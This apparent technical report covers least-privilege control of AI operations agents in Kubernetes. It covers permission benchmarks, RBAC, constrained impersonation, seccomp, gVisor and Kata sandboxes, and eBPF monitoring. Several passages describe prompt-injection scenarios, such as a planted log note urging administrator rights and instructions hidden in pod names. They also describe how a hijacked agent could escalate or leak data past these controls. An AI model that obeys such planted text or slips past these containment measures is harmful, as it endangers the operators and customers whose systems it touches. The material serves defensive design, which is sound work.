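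*Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) presents AuthBench, the most direct test of whether a model can predict the permissions a task needs. The benchmark has 120 realistic terminal tasks. For each one, a model receives an instruction and a terminal environment, and must write a policy stating which files the agent may read, write or execute. People reviewed the correct permissions, and programs check whether the task still works under the model's policy and whether attacks succeed.

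Frontier models often made both kinds of error in the same benchmark, leaving out permissions the task needed while granting unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter would therefore not fix the omissions. More reasoning didn't help either, because it made each model more consistent in granting either too many permissions or too few. Yan and colleagues got better results by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task and lists every permission it might need, then checks whether the task justifies each one and how sensitive it is. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too few permissions, and attacks succeeded less often against every model tested.

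*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related judgement on ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models first chose among skills, which are packaged written instructions for a kind of job. In a separate test, they chose tools to carry out a skill the researchers had assigned. They didn't write policies in either test. The 600 skill requests and 1,543 tool requests covered email, online shopping and files. The researchers set up each request so that a narrow option was enough, but broader options would also work.

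The models failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of the skill requests and 45.2% to 66.6% of the tool requests. A failure here means choosing something broader than necessary or giving no usable answer. The wording of the request made an enormous difference:

| Choice | Kind of request | Failures, range across ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Needed authority is nearly explicit | 3.3% to 16.7% |
| Skill | Wording implies a wider scope than needed | 75.3% to 87.3% |
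| Tools | Narrowest tools are straightforward | 4.5% to 50.9% |
| Tools | A broader tool needs fewer parameters | 75.0% to 97.8% |
| Tools | Request is close to the skill's stated limit | 71.1% to 96.0% |

Between 17.1% and 28.9% of the tool choices in Li and colleagues' results were too narrow, depending on the model, although they conclude that models always err towards more privilege. These figures come from subtracting exact matches and failures from 100%, because the benchmark labels answers that are too narrow separately and leaves them out of the failure rate. This agrees with AuthBench. A model that predicts the grant for the checkout repair may well omit a permission the repair needs and include one it doesn't.

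The failure rates also seem hard to reconcile with Xu's finding that models choose a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. This may be partly because Xu told the models to minimise authority, while models in the skill test got no such instruction. Xu also had the models choose from a list of whole grants that were all sufficient, whereas in the tool test they had to assemble a set from more than fifty tools and failed if they included one harmless extra. These results suggest that ordinary software should list the sufficient grants wherever it can, and the model should only choose among them.

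Vague requests are partly a problem of missing information, which a better model can't supply. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied model-based checkers that approve or block an agent's actions in place of the user. On a set of 132 actions, adding explicit rules about what the user had authorized cut the checkers' miss rates from 67–92% to 8–26%. It also reduced wrongful blocking. When the researchers reran whole tasks with the rules in place, none of the three coding agents proposed an action outside those rules.

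That is a large improvement, but in FORTIS the models often chose tools beyond a skill's limits even though they had a document describing those limits. The rules in Yang and colleagues' experiment were part of the request and specific to it, whereas a FORTIS skill document averages 780 tokens (word fragments) and describes a general kind of job. This may explain the difference, though no experiment has compared the two directly. In either case, someone has to write the rules, and a developer's request such as "fix checkout" doesn't contain any.

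Training may also help. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model by penalising it for using more authority than a task required. The share of test runs with excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, and the model completed more tasks. But each of the 2,000 synthetic tasks came with a predefined limit on the authority it needed, so the method depends on someone having already worked out those limits for the training tasks. Tu and Tu intend it to supplement permission gates and sandboxes, not replace them.

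### Reading first, changing later

A team doesn't have to fix the whole grant before the agent starts. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the agent first gets enough access to explore, then looks for an adequate plan within its grant, and asks separately for anything more. For the checkout repair, this could work as follows:

1. The agent starts with permission to list pods, read their logs and read Deployments in staging.
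2. It finds that the container exceeds its memory limit, and proposes raising the limit.
3. The system that issues grants adds permission to patch the Deployment named checkout.
4. When the new pods are running, the system removes that permission.

The permission granted for the change can now depend on the diagnosis. If the logs had shown a rejected password instead, the agent would have asked for a different permission, and nobody would have had to predict which fault it would find.

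*Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one source file to another. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the command that runs the test. A contract written beforehand lists the second file as something the agent may request. The agent can select a rule from the contract but can't add one. PORTICO, the software that enforces the contract, should grant access to the second file when the agent reaches that part of the job and revoke it afterwards. It should deny a request for a plausible-looking packaging note because the contract doesn't include it.

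That restriction matters because the agent makes its second request after reading text that an attacker may have written. If an attacker uses the delivery note in checkout's log to recommend administrator rights, the agent may ask for them, but no available rule grants them. The contract doesn't protect against a false diagnosis that leads to a listed permission, so an attacker could still use a planted note to get the agent to patch checkout when nothing is wrong with it.

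The reading stage also carries some risk. Logs can contain customers' details, and reading a Secret can do lasting damage because a stolen password may work outside the cluster. The first grant should therefore leave out Secrets, even though this means another request when a password is the cause.

In Xu's test of 23,448 synthetic workflows using Google's tables, permissions granted step by step rarely added up to more than a single well-planned grant. Taking the narrowest minimal grant at each step led to the same total as planning the whole workflow in 98.8% to 99.5% of cases. Always taking the widest minimal grant exceeded that total in only 5.5%. Google's permissions nest unusually neatly, so other systems may do worse, but the result gives little reason to avoid granting permissions in stages.

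Staging handles vague requests only if the agent or the user settles which object is meant before the second grant, which permits the change. Otherwise that grant is based on the agent's guess. Novel faults are difficult because a contract can list only the repairs that administrators have thought of. When the agent finds a fault that needs a different repair, someone has to decide during the task whether to extend the grant.

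## What can Kubernetes RBAC withhold from an agent?

RBAC can deny an agent access to a namespace, to a kind of object and, for some verbs, to every object not on a list of names. The API server enforces these limits, so they hold regardless of what text the agent has read. But RBAC does not limit what the agent writes into an object it may change, and some permissions, such as the permission to patch a Deployment, indirectly grant others. To repair checkout directly, ops-agent needs that permission.

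### From request to verdict

To raise checkout's memory limit, ops-agent sends the API server a PATCH request for `/apis/apps/v1/namespaces/staging/deployments/checkout`, with the new limit in the body and a token in a header. The API server first authenticates the request by verifying the token and identifying the caller. Here the caller is `system:serviceaccount:agents:ops-agent`, an account that the team keeps in a separate namespace called `agents`.

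According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, the API server authorizes a request after authenticating the caller, and denies it by default. The server reduces the request to a few attributes: the caller, the verb (patch), the API group (apps, the family of resources that includes Deployments), the resource (deployments), the namespace (staging) and the name (checkout). The RBAC check succeeds if any rule allows that combination. Admission control examines the body only after the request is authorized, and before the API server stores the change.

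Authorization ignores the request body. *KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025), a proposal to extend Kubernetes authorization, explains that decoding the body of a request that could never succeed would waste memory and give attackers a way to overload the server. Admission steps may also rewrite the object after authorization, and the old version of the object becomes available only just before storage.

Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes four kinds of object. A Role lists permissions within one namespace. A ClusterRole belongs to no namespace, so it can also cover resources outside namespaces, such as nodes. A RoleBinding grants either kind of role to users, groups or service accounts within one namespace, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. The binding therefore determines how widely a ClusterRole's permissions apply.

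A rule combines API groups, resources and verbs. It can also name individual objects under `resourceNames`. Some resources have subresources, which a rule writes after a slash, so `pods/log` means the logs of pods. A role for the checkout repair could look like this:

```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-repair
  namespace: staging
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]            # the core group
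  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: ops-agent-checkout-repair
  namespace: staging
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: ops-agent
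  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
  kind: Role
  name: checkout-repair
```

If ops-agent holds nothing else, the API server will answer its requests as follows:

| Request from ops-agent | Answer |
|---|---|
| Read the log of any pod in staging | Allowed |
| Raise the memory limit of checkout in staging | Allowed |
| Set the replicas of checkout in staging to zero | Allowed |
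| Replace the container image of checkout in staging | Allowed |
| Patch checkout-legacy in staging | Refused |
| Patch checkout in production | Refused |
| Delete a pod or a Deployment | Refused |
| Read a Secret | Refused |

These few lines of configuration prevent the agent from patching the two most likely wrong targets, checkout-legacy and the production checkout, even if it has misread the request or followed a planted instruction.

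### What a rule cannot express

RBAC cannot set conditions on content, which is the reason for the third and fourth rows of the table. Teams usually grant the broad permission in RBAC and reject the unwanted changes at admission. Käldström notes that this splits one policy across two systems, and that whoever writes it must activate the rejection before the permission, or the unwanted changes will be allowed until the rejection is active.

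His proposal, conditional authorization, would let a single policy cover both stages. Suppose the policy for ops-agent is

caller = ops-agent ∧ verb = patch ∧ namespace = staging ∧ new image = old image.

When the agent patches checkout in staging, the first three parts are true at authorization. The API server checks the remaining part, "new image = old image", at admission, when it has both versions of the object. When the agent tries the same patch in production, the third part is false, so the API server can refuse the request without decoding the body. A caller could also ask in advance which conditions apply to it. This would help an agent plan within its current grant, since today it learns of an admission rule only by breaking it.

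Teams can't count on this feature yet. Käldström first aimed for an alpha (early experimental) release in Kubernetes v1.36, then for v1.37. The newsletter Last Week In Kubernetes Development reported the first of a series of code changes in May 2026. But neither the v1.37 announcement (Kubernetes, 2026), published on 26 August, nor the list of 19 security-related changes in *Kubernetes 1.37* (Jimenez Cerrada, 2026) mentions the feature. The announcement doesn't describe every alpha feature, so the code may still be in the release. In any case, draft Kubernetes documentation has the feature switched off by default. The proposal also leaves Role objects as they are, so a team would need a different authorizer to write the conditions. At first, the conditions would apply to changes but not to reads.

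RBAC has no deny rules either, so one role can't cancel a permission that another grants. To let ops-agent patch any of staging's forty Deployments except the shared database, the team has to list the other thirty-nine by name and keep the list current. The agent can also gain permissions from a binding made for somebody else. Every service account belongs to the group `system:serviceaccounts`, so a role bound to that group also applies to ops-agent. Kubernetes discourages such bindings but allows them. Reading the checkout-repair role is therefore not enough to know what the agent can do. AWS's *Harden Kubernetes RBAC in Amazon EKS* recommends running `kubectl auth can-i --list` with the account's name to see its actual permissions. The command covers one namespace at a time, so the team should run it for both production and staging.

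A binding also has no end date. If the team stages the repair, another program has to create the binding that allows the patch and later delete it. If that program crashes in between, the agent keeps the permission. An expiring token doesn't solve this, because the agent's next token will have the same permission as long as the binding exists.

A `resourceNames` list restricts a rule to individual objects, but less effectively than it appears to. The API server can't apply the list to requests that delete a whole collection. It also can't apply it to most create requests, because it may not know the new object's name yet. Nor can a rule match names by a pattern such as "every pod whose name starts with checkout". Since Kubernetes gives replacement pods new names, the only practical way to let ops-agent read checkout's logs is to let it read all the logs in staging. AWS describes the same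 problem with storage drivers. A driver that needs to modify the node it runs on gets permission to modify every node in the cluster.

Since Kubernetes v1.34, authorizers can use the label and field selectors in a request to list, watch or delete a collection of objects, as *KEP-4601* (2024) proposed. An external authorizer could use this to let an agent list only the pods labelled `app: checkout`. But a Role has no field for labels, and a request for a log names one pod instead of using a selector, so the change would not narrow ops-agent's access to logs.

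### Permissions that bring others with them

Some permissions give their holder much more than the verb and resource indicate:

| Permission | What else it gives |
|---|---|
| Create pods | The API access of any service account in the namespace, and the Secrets that pods there can use |
| Read Secrets | Every password stored in them, and any service account credentials |
| Run commands in a container (`pods/exec`) | The container's files, network access and credentials |
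| Issue tokens (`serviceaccounts/token`) | The API access of the account the token identifies |
| Impersonate a user | Everything that user may do |

Kubernetes comes with ready-made roles called view, edit and admin, and a team in a hurry may well give an agent edit in staging. That role can't change other roles, but Kubernetes warns that its holder can read Secrets and run pods as any service account in the namespace, and so gain the access of all of them. The view role leaves out Secrets for this reason. Podala Narasimha would exclude Secrets, `pods/exec`, `serviceaccounts/token` and the RBAC objects themselves from an agent's normal role. (The API server already stops callers from granting permissions they lack, unless they hold the special verbs escalate or bind.)

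The checkout-repair role has much the same effect as the first permission in the table, although it contains none of the permissions listed there. A Deployment's pod template specifies the image, service account and Secrets its pods use, so anyone who can patch the template can decide what runs in staging and under which identity. The API server refuses ops-agent's direct requests to read a Secret, but a pod can still use one.

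The agent has no rights in production, but if any service account in staging does, permission to patch one staging Deployment can give the agent those rights. The team therefore has to check the accounts in staging as carefully as the agent's own. It also has a reason to keep ops-agent's account in a separate namespace, so that somebody who can create pods in staging can't run them under that account. An admission rule could block changes to the sensitive fields of the template. Sending the repair as a pull request avoids the problem more completely, if somebody reviews the whole change.

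Permission to create pods can also let an agent escape its namespace if the cluster accepts pods with privileged settings, which may give access to the underlying node. AWS warns that a process that escapes its container may be able to reach the tokens of other pods on that node. Some of these tokens belong to drivers and network plugins that run on every node, often with broad permissions. AWS recommends enforcing at least the baseline Pod Security Standard everywhere and the stricter "restricted" standard in namespaces that run ordinary workloads.

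### One account per agent

Kubernetes recommends a dedicated service account for each application. A pod that doesn't specify an account runs under its namespace's default one, so adding a permission to that account for an agent also gives it to every other pod that uses the account. Podala Narasimha recommends a dedicated account for each agent and each class of tool server, and would give no token to the sandboxes where an agent runs code it has just written.

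Tokens should be short-lived and bound to an audience, the service meant to accept them. If ops-agent's token for a log-search service leaks, the API server will reject it because the token names a different audience. A short lifetime limits how long anyone can use a token that ends up in a ticket or a chat channel. Neither property restrains the agent, which gets a new token whenever the old one expires. In Podala Narasimha's design, the agent's pod has no network route to the API server. Tool servers hold the credentials and make the calls, so a hijacked agent has no cluster token to copy.

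Cloud providers can also tie a cloud role to a service account. A pod that runs under that account receives temporary credentials for services outside the cluster, such as storage or databases, which is safer than keeping a permanent key in a file. However, ops-agent can then do anything that either its RBAC permissions or its cloud role allows. AWS points out that someone with an exposed service account token can use it to get the cloud credentials too. If ops-agent's cloud role allows it to delete the production database, restricting its RBAC permissions to certain namespaces does not protect the database.

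A dedicated account separates agents from one another but not the tasks of a single agent. Suppose ops-agent is working on two tickets at once and receives permission to patch checkout for one of them. The API server can't distinguish the two sessions, so the permission is available in both. A separate account for each session would fix this but would require creating and removing many more accounts. In KubeFM's *Securing AI agents in Kubernetes*, an interview from October 2026, the security consultant Andrew Martin describes agent identity as "still wide open". He explains that some identity vendors would issue a human-style identity to every agent, sub-agent and possibly tool call, while existing workload identity systems work at the scale of the largest cloud providers.

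### Acting on a developer's authority

To keep ops-agent from becoming a confused deputy, the cluster should let it do only what both it and the developer are allowed to do. Kubernetes can get close to this through impersonation, where a caller authenticates as itself and adds headers naming another user. The API server checks that the caller may impersonate that user, then evaluates the request as if that user had sent it.

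The older form of impersonation doesn't restrict an agent enough. Kubernetes' *User Impersonation* explains that the verb `impersonate` lets a caller do everything the impersonated user can do, in every namespace. The agent therefore has the combined permissions of everyone it may impersonate. If it may impersonate thirty developers and one of them is a cluster administrator, a hijacked agent that can choose the impersonation header has administrator access.

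A newer form, constrained impersonation, adds a second limit. The caller needs one permission for the identity and another for the action. In ops-agent's case, the rules would look like this:

```yaml
# In a ClusterRole: whom the agent may act as
- apiGroups: ["authentication.k8s.io"]
  resources: ["users"]
  resourceNames: ["dana@example.com"]
  verbs: ["impersonate:user-info"]

# In a Role in staging: what it may do while acting as her
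- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  verbs: ["impersonate-on:user-info:patch"]
```

When an agent impersonates a user, RBAC rules can limit whom it may impersonate and which actions it may take while doing so. A request succeeds only if it falls within both limits and the user also has permission to make it. For example, a user named Dana can't use the agent to patch anything she couldn't patch herself, and the agent can't use her access to production if its impersonation rules don't allow it. Even if a hijacked agent impersonates the most powerful user available to it, it can take only the actions those rules allow. The team should also remove the patch permission from the agent's own role. Otherwise, the agent can send the request without the impersonation headers and avoid these limits.

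The feature is further along than conditional authorization. It has been in beta and on by default since v1.36, and Kubernetes' *KEP-5284* (2025) schedules the stable version for v1.38. But if the new checks fail, the API server falls back to the old impersonate verb, so the new checks don't constrain an agent that still holds that verb. The API server also doesn't look up Dana's groups, where many organisations put their permissions. The caller has to supply the groups and needs permission for each one. An agent that may use both Dana's name and an administrators' group could combine them even if Dana isn't a member, so the agent shouldn't be given permission to use powerful groups.

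Constrained impersonation can't pair particular people with particular actions. A team that wants the agent to patch staging for Dana and production for Lee has to allow both actions for both people. The risk is limited because the API server still refuses the production patch if Dana has no rights there. The risk is greater when the model chooses the name, since it could choose Lee for Dana's task. The harness or a gateway should set the impersonation header from the developer's login and prevent the model from changing it.

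In token exchange, a gateway replaces the developer's token with a narrower one that names both her and the agent, and each tool server allows only what both may do. Podala Narasimha proposes this for tools behind a gateway, alongside impersonation for the Kubernetes API. The agent can't act as another developer by changing a header, because the developer's name is inside a signed token, but every tool server has to implement the permission check correctly.

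Delegation helps most when the requester has fewer rights than the agent. It helps little when the requester is an administrator, and not at all when an alert starts the task, because then there is no requester. It also doesn't stop prompt injection. Malicious instructions in a delivery note can still steer the agent towards anything that both it and the requester are allowed to do.

### Agents that only read

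Many operations tasks need very little write access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team serving models to Kiro, an AWS coding tool. Reads made up 96.9% of its tool calls, and its connections to the team's AWS accounts were read-only. It once posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after an overnight alarm, so the on-call engineer only had to decide what to do. Another time, it matched errors to routing records and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the service's isolated cells, which pointed to a quota problem rather than a model-wide shortage.

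The team reported these figures about its own product, and they describe triage. An agent that makes repairs would need more writes. The percentage also measures the share of calls rather than tasks. At 3.1%, about one call in 32 was something other than a read, so a long investigation could easily include one or two. The checkout repair might take twenty reads and a single patch, and the patch is the part that can take the service down. Still, the figure shows that a team can withhold write access to production and get a useful diagnosis.

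RBAC enforces a read-only role better than any other limit, because it only has to check the verb of a request and doesn't have to judge the content. If an agent with this role tried to change the wrong Deployment, it would get an error. Podala Narasimha makes read-only access the default for agents, and it is a sensible place to start with ops-agent.

Nobody can take back a customer's address once it has left the cluster, so Somarouthu's description of reads as safe and reversible is true of the systems the agent reads but not of the information. Denying the agent access to Secrets removes the most obvious danger, but developers also put passwords in ConfigMaps (objects meant for ordinary settings), Deployment manifests and, by accident, logs. If a hosted model runs the agent, everything the agent reads goes to the model's provider. Kubernetes releases also keep adding information to the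 API. Jimenez Cerrada notes that the new data in v1.37 could help an attacker understand a company's infrastructure, and advises teams to review who can read it.

An agent can also encounter planted instructions in what it reads. Martin points out that even a pod's name can carry one. A read-only agent that follows such an instruction can't alter the cluster, but it may be able to leak what it has read through a ticket, a chat message or a web request. Podala Narasimha advises against combining untrusted input, sensitive data and outside communication in one session. RBAC can reduce the sensitive data the agent can read, but it doesn't control network traffic or tools outside the cluster.

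An agent with read-only access to production can still write elsewhere. The Kiro agent posts to tickets, drafts new playbooks and saves corrections that later sessions load. Somarouthu reports that the pipeline for saving these corrections once accepted whatever text was pending. The engineer who receives the agent's diagnosis can change production, so a planted log line may still do damage if she trusts the diagnosis. The agent links each claim to the query behind it, which she can check, but a query that returns the planted line will appear to support the claim.

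## What do seccomp and sandboxes add?

Seccomp and sandboxes protect the machine an agent runs on and the other programs on that machine. They matter most when the agent runs code it has just written. They can't block only the harmful requests to the Kubernetes API, because the API server carries out requests elsewhere, and harmful and harmless requests look the same to a filter on the agent's machine. Limits on network traffic can stop the agent from reaching the API server, but they can't filter out only the harmful requests either. These restrictions also make agents slower, more expensive and somewhat less successful.

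### How seccomp filters a system call

A program can't open a file or send data by itself. It has to ask the kernel, the core of the operating system, by making a system call. Seccomp is a Linux feature that runs a filter on each of these calls. Suppose ops-agent writes a short script to count the errors in a saved log, and the script opens the file:

1. The script makes the system call `openat`, handing the kernel the call's number and its arguments.
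2. The kernel runs the filter on the number and arguments before it does anything else.
3. Depending on the filter's answer, the kernel opens the file, returns an error to the script or kills the process.

The filter runs on every system call (Kerrisk, 2023, *Seccomp*), and a process can't remove it once it is installed. Child processes inherit the filter, so the script can't escape it by starting another program.

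According to the Linux kernel documentation, a seccomp filter can't follow pointers, so when an argument is the memory address of some data, the filter can't read the data. `openat` takes its read and write flags as a plain number, so a filter can allow reading and refuse writing. But it takes the file's name as a pointer, so a filter can't allow one file and refuse another. This limit prevents an attack in which another thread swaps the name after the filter checks it and before the file is opened. The same documentation warns that system call filtering "isn't a sandbox", only a tool for people who build one.

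Container runtimes, the programs that start containers, read these rules from a profile. A heavily shortened one looks like this:

```json
{
  "defaultAction": "SCMP_ACT_ERRNO",
  "syscalls": [
    {"names": ["openat", "read", "write", "connect", "execve"],
     "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW"},
    {"names": ["socket"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_ALLOW",
     "args": [{"index": 0, "value": 2, "op": "SCMP_CMP_EQ"}]},
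    {"names": ["init_module"], "action": "SCMP_ACT_KILL_PROCESS"}
  ]
}
```

This profile allows five common system calls. It also allows `socket`, but only if the first argument is 2, the number for ordinary internet (IPv4) connections. It kills any process that tries to load a module into the kernel and returns an error for any other call. A real program needs many more calls than these.

### Default and custom profiles

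A pod can run with no seccomp profile, with the container runtime's default profile, or with a custom profile stored on the node. The default profile allows enough for most programs and blocks system calls that containers rarely need. Kubernetes' *Seccomp and Kubernetes* notes that privileged containers always run without a profile. According to guidance from the security company Trend Micro, other pods also run without one, for historical reasons, unless somebody enables a profile. The "restricted" Pod Security Standard requires one.

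To write a custom profile, a team usually records the calls a program makes during normal work and allows only those. This is a form of log mining and has the same weakness. It can work well for a service like checkout, whose code changes only when somebody releases a new version, but the agent writes new programs as it works. For example, an agent that has only run scripts to count errors may later need to reproduce a hang in its own container and attach a debugger, which uses `ptrace`, a call none of those scripts made. A process can't remove its filter, so nobody can loosen the profile during the task, and the agent needs a new container with a different profile.

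The tighter profile also wouldn't help much against a hijacked agent, because a script that posts a summary of the log to a ticket makes much the same system calls as one that posts customers' addresses to an attacker. A tight profile does reduce the amount of kernel code that a malicious script can reach and attack. That helps, but for an agent that improvises, the practical choice is the default profile combined with stronger isolation around the container.

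### Two requests that look alike

Suppose ops-agent uses kubectl first to list the pods in staging and then to delete the production namespace. The system calls that send those two requests might look like this:

```
write(7, 0xc0001a4000, 212)    # list the pods in staging
write(7, 0xc0001a4000, 198)    # delete the namespace production
```

The arguments are the number of the network connection, a pointer to the data and the data's length. The filter can't follow the pointer to read the data, which kubectl has already encrypted anyway. A stricter filter could refuse both writes, but then the agent couldn't use the cluster at all.

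The API server decrypts an agent's request to delete a resource, so RBAC can compare the verb and namespace with the agent's grant and refuse the deletion. Seccomp can't make up for a grant that is too wide. Killing the agent's process a second later doesn't help either, because the API server has already accepted the request. But RBAC has no effect on a script that attacks the kernel of the node it runs on.

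RBAC and sandboxing depend on each other. RBAC limits ops-agent to its own permissions only if the agent's scripts can't break out of their container and take another pod's token.

### Stronger isolation

Linux splits the powers of root, the all-powerful account, into units called capabilities, which are unrelated to Hardy's tickets. One allows a process to change firewall rules, for example. A container that runs the agent's scripts can drop all of these capabilities and run as an ordinary user. It can also have a read-only file system with a small writable area for temporary files, so a script can't replace installed programs. Scripts can still read files on a read-only file system, so the container image shouldn't hold any credentials.

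All of these measures leave the container sharing a kernel with everything else on the node. Superuser, the online magazine of the foundation that hosts Kata Containers, calls this the core weakness of ordinary containers, because an attacker who escapes one lands on the host's kernel and can move across the cluster from there. The foundation has an interest in saying so, but the point is widely accepted. Two established tools address it:

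- **gVisor** puts a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It handles the container's system calls itself, so a script can reach much less of the host's kernel. Google built it and, according to Bradstock (2026), in *Open infrastructure for autonomous agents comes to CNCF*, has donated it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which also hosts Kubernetes.
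- **Kata Containers** runs each pod in a lightweight virtual machine. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains that the workload gets a dedicated kernel and shares none with the host.

In November 2026, AWS introduced a similar option called Nitro Sandboxes. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM Security*, reports that each supported pod can run in its own virtual machine, which sits beside the rented server that supplies its memory and processors rather than nested inside it. A second mode also protects the workload from the host's administrators. AWS charges nothing extra for the feature.

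How much sandboxing slows scripts down depends heavily on what they do. Podala Narasimha notes that gVisor is slower for work that makes many system calls, but gives no figures. AWS claims "near-native" performance for Nitro Sandboxes, but only for computation and memory, not for disk access or start-up time. A log-counting script that spends most of its time waiting for a log server would probably slow down little under gVisor, while compiling a large program, which opens thousands of small files, could slow down a lot. A team can measure the effect on its own agent by timing a few typical scripts under each runtime.

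### The Agent Sandbox project

Running every script in a fresh, isolated pod takes some machinery, and the Kubernetes project has started to standardise it. Agent Sandbox, which Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) introduced, adds a Sandbox object for a single pod with a stable identity and storage that can survive restarts. The installation instructions in Agent Sandbox's *Overview* recommend pinning a version in production and give v1.0.2 as the one to pin. The Sandbox object itself is at v1beta1. Podala Narasimha's hardened example, published in October 2026, still uses v1alpha1. Updated and adapted for ops-agent's scripts, it looks like this:

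```yaml
apiVersion: agents.x-k8s.io/v1beta1
kind: Sandbox
metadata:
  name: checkout-diagnosis
  namespace: agent-sandboxes
spec:
  podTemplate:
    spec:
      runtimeClassName: gvisor
      automountServiceAccountToken: false
      securityContext:
        runAsNonRoot: true
        runAsUser: 1000
        seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
      containers:
      - name: runtime
        image: registry.example/python-tools:1.4
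        securityContext:
          allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
          readOnlyRootFilesystem: true
          capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
```

Agent Sandbox manages pods and leaves the isolation to gVisor or Kata, so the line `runtimeClassName: gvisor` is important, but it is easy to forget. The first example in its *Overview* doesn't set a runtime, so on a cluster with ordinary defaults that Sandbox would run as a normal container on the shared kernel. To prevent this, Agent Sandbox publishes an admission policy that rejects any Sandbox not set to use gVisor.

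A Sandbox can also have a shutdown set for a specific date and time, an option Google added because agents are unpredictable. Shutdown removes the script and anything else running in the pod, but it doesn't revoke permissions the agent holds elsewhere.

Separate sandboxes for each session are only practical if they start quickly. *Running Agents on Kubernetes with Agent Sandbox* (Kubernetes, 2026) describes a pool of sandboxes that the controller starts in advance and hands over on request. Idle pods cost money, so Google Cloud's managed version backs the pool with suspended virtual machines, which are cheaper to keep. Podala Narasimha warns against reusing a sandbox for different users, because files left by one session can influence the next.

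### Limits on network traffic

A sandbox with its own kernel can still send a customer's address to anyone on the internet unless its network access is restricted. In Podala Narasimha's design, agents and sandboxes start with no network access in either direction. The design then lets the agent reach the cluster's name service, a gateway in front of its tools, and its model's endpoint. Sandboxes normally get no outside access.

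Standard Kubernetes network policies use IP addresses, so they are awkward for outside services whose addresses change. Podala Narasimha therefore uses Cilium, a networking add-on whose policies can list hostnames. A hostname rule limits where an agent can send data but doesn't check the data itself. If the rule lets ops-agent connect to the API server, it allows both the pod listing and the namespace deletion, as seccomp does. If ops-agent can connect to the ticket system, it can put a password in a ticket. The gateway or the API server therefore still has to check each request.

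### Monitoring the kernel with eBPF

eBPF, a more powerful successor to the filter language behind seccomp, lets administrators attach small programs to events throughout the kernel. These programs can collect details that a seccomp filter can't, such as the name of the file a process is opening. Podala Narasimha names two tools that use eBPF in clusters, Falco and Tetragon. Falco mainly raises alerts, while Tetragon can also make a system call fail, or kill the process that made it.

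For ops-agent, a team could write a rule that kills any process other than the harness if it opens the file containing the agent's token. Other rules could block a particular program from starting or refuse connections to a particular address. A team can often write such rules without knowing the agent's task. The rules can't check what a Kubernetes request contains, because the request is normally encrypted by the time it reaches the kernel. An eBPF program can sometimes read the text before then by attaching to the encryption library, but a script the agent wrote may use its own.

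Stronger isolation also makes this monitoring harder. Under Kata, a script's system calls go to the virtual machine's kernel, so a monitor on the host doesn't receive them. Under gVisor, the host mostly receives gVisor's own calls. A team that wants both strong isolation and monitoring has to collect events from inside the sandbox as well.

### What the restrictions cost

A restricted agent can fail at work it could otherwise do. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds restrictions to an existing set of 89 command-line tasks. They tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three times on each task under each policy. The restrictions fall on three axes (network traffic, the file system and privilege), and the researchers combined them into three levels:

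- **Control.** The agent runs as root, with open network access and a writable file system.
- **Non-root.** The agent runs as an ordinary user. Nothing else changes.
- **NIST-derived high.** The agent can reach only 205 listed domains and write only to a few directories, and it has no way to regain privileges. The name refers to a catalogue of security controls from the US standards agency.

Seccomp filters, firewall rules and a proxy helped enforce the restrictions. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they saw only ordinary error messages when an action was blocked.

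| | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success, all 89 tasks | 73.7% | 61.4% | 59.4% |
| Mean success, 82 tasks that remain possible | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Success lost, range across models | – | 9.0 to 15.3 points | 7.1 to 18.3 points |
| Change in cost, range across models | – | −1% to +81% | +16% to +167% |
| Change in cost, median model | – | +20% | +32% |

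(The ranges and the median are for all 89 tasks. The means for all 89 tasks, the median costs and the non-root ranges come from averaging or comparing the paper's results for each model.)

Removing root access, which a production team should do anyway, caused most of the drop in task success. Adding the network, file system and remaining privilege restrictions lowered success by only about two more points on average. The last step added these restrictions all at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Part of the loss was unavoidable, since seven tasks are impossible under the strictest policy, six of them because they require writing to a protected directory.

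The restrictions affected models' success rates and costs differently. Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points, and its cost rose by 21.4%. GPT-5.6 Luna attempted two tasks 100 times per condition, and the median cost roughly tripled. Its success rate fell from 90% to 29% on one task and didn't fall on the other. Nearly all of the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a set of tools from source after failing to install it.

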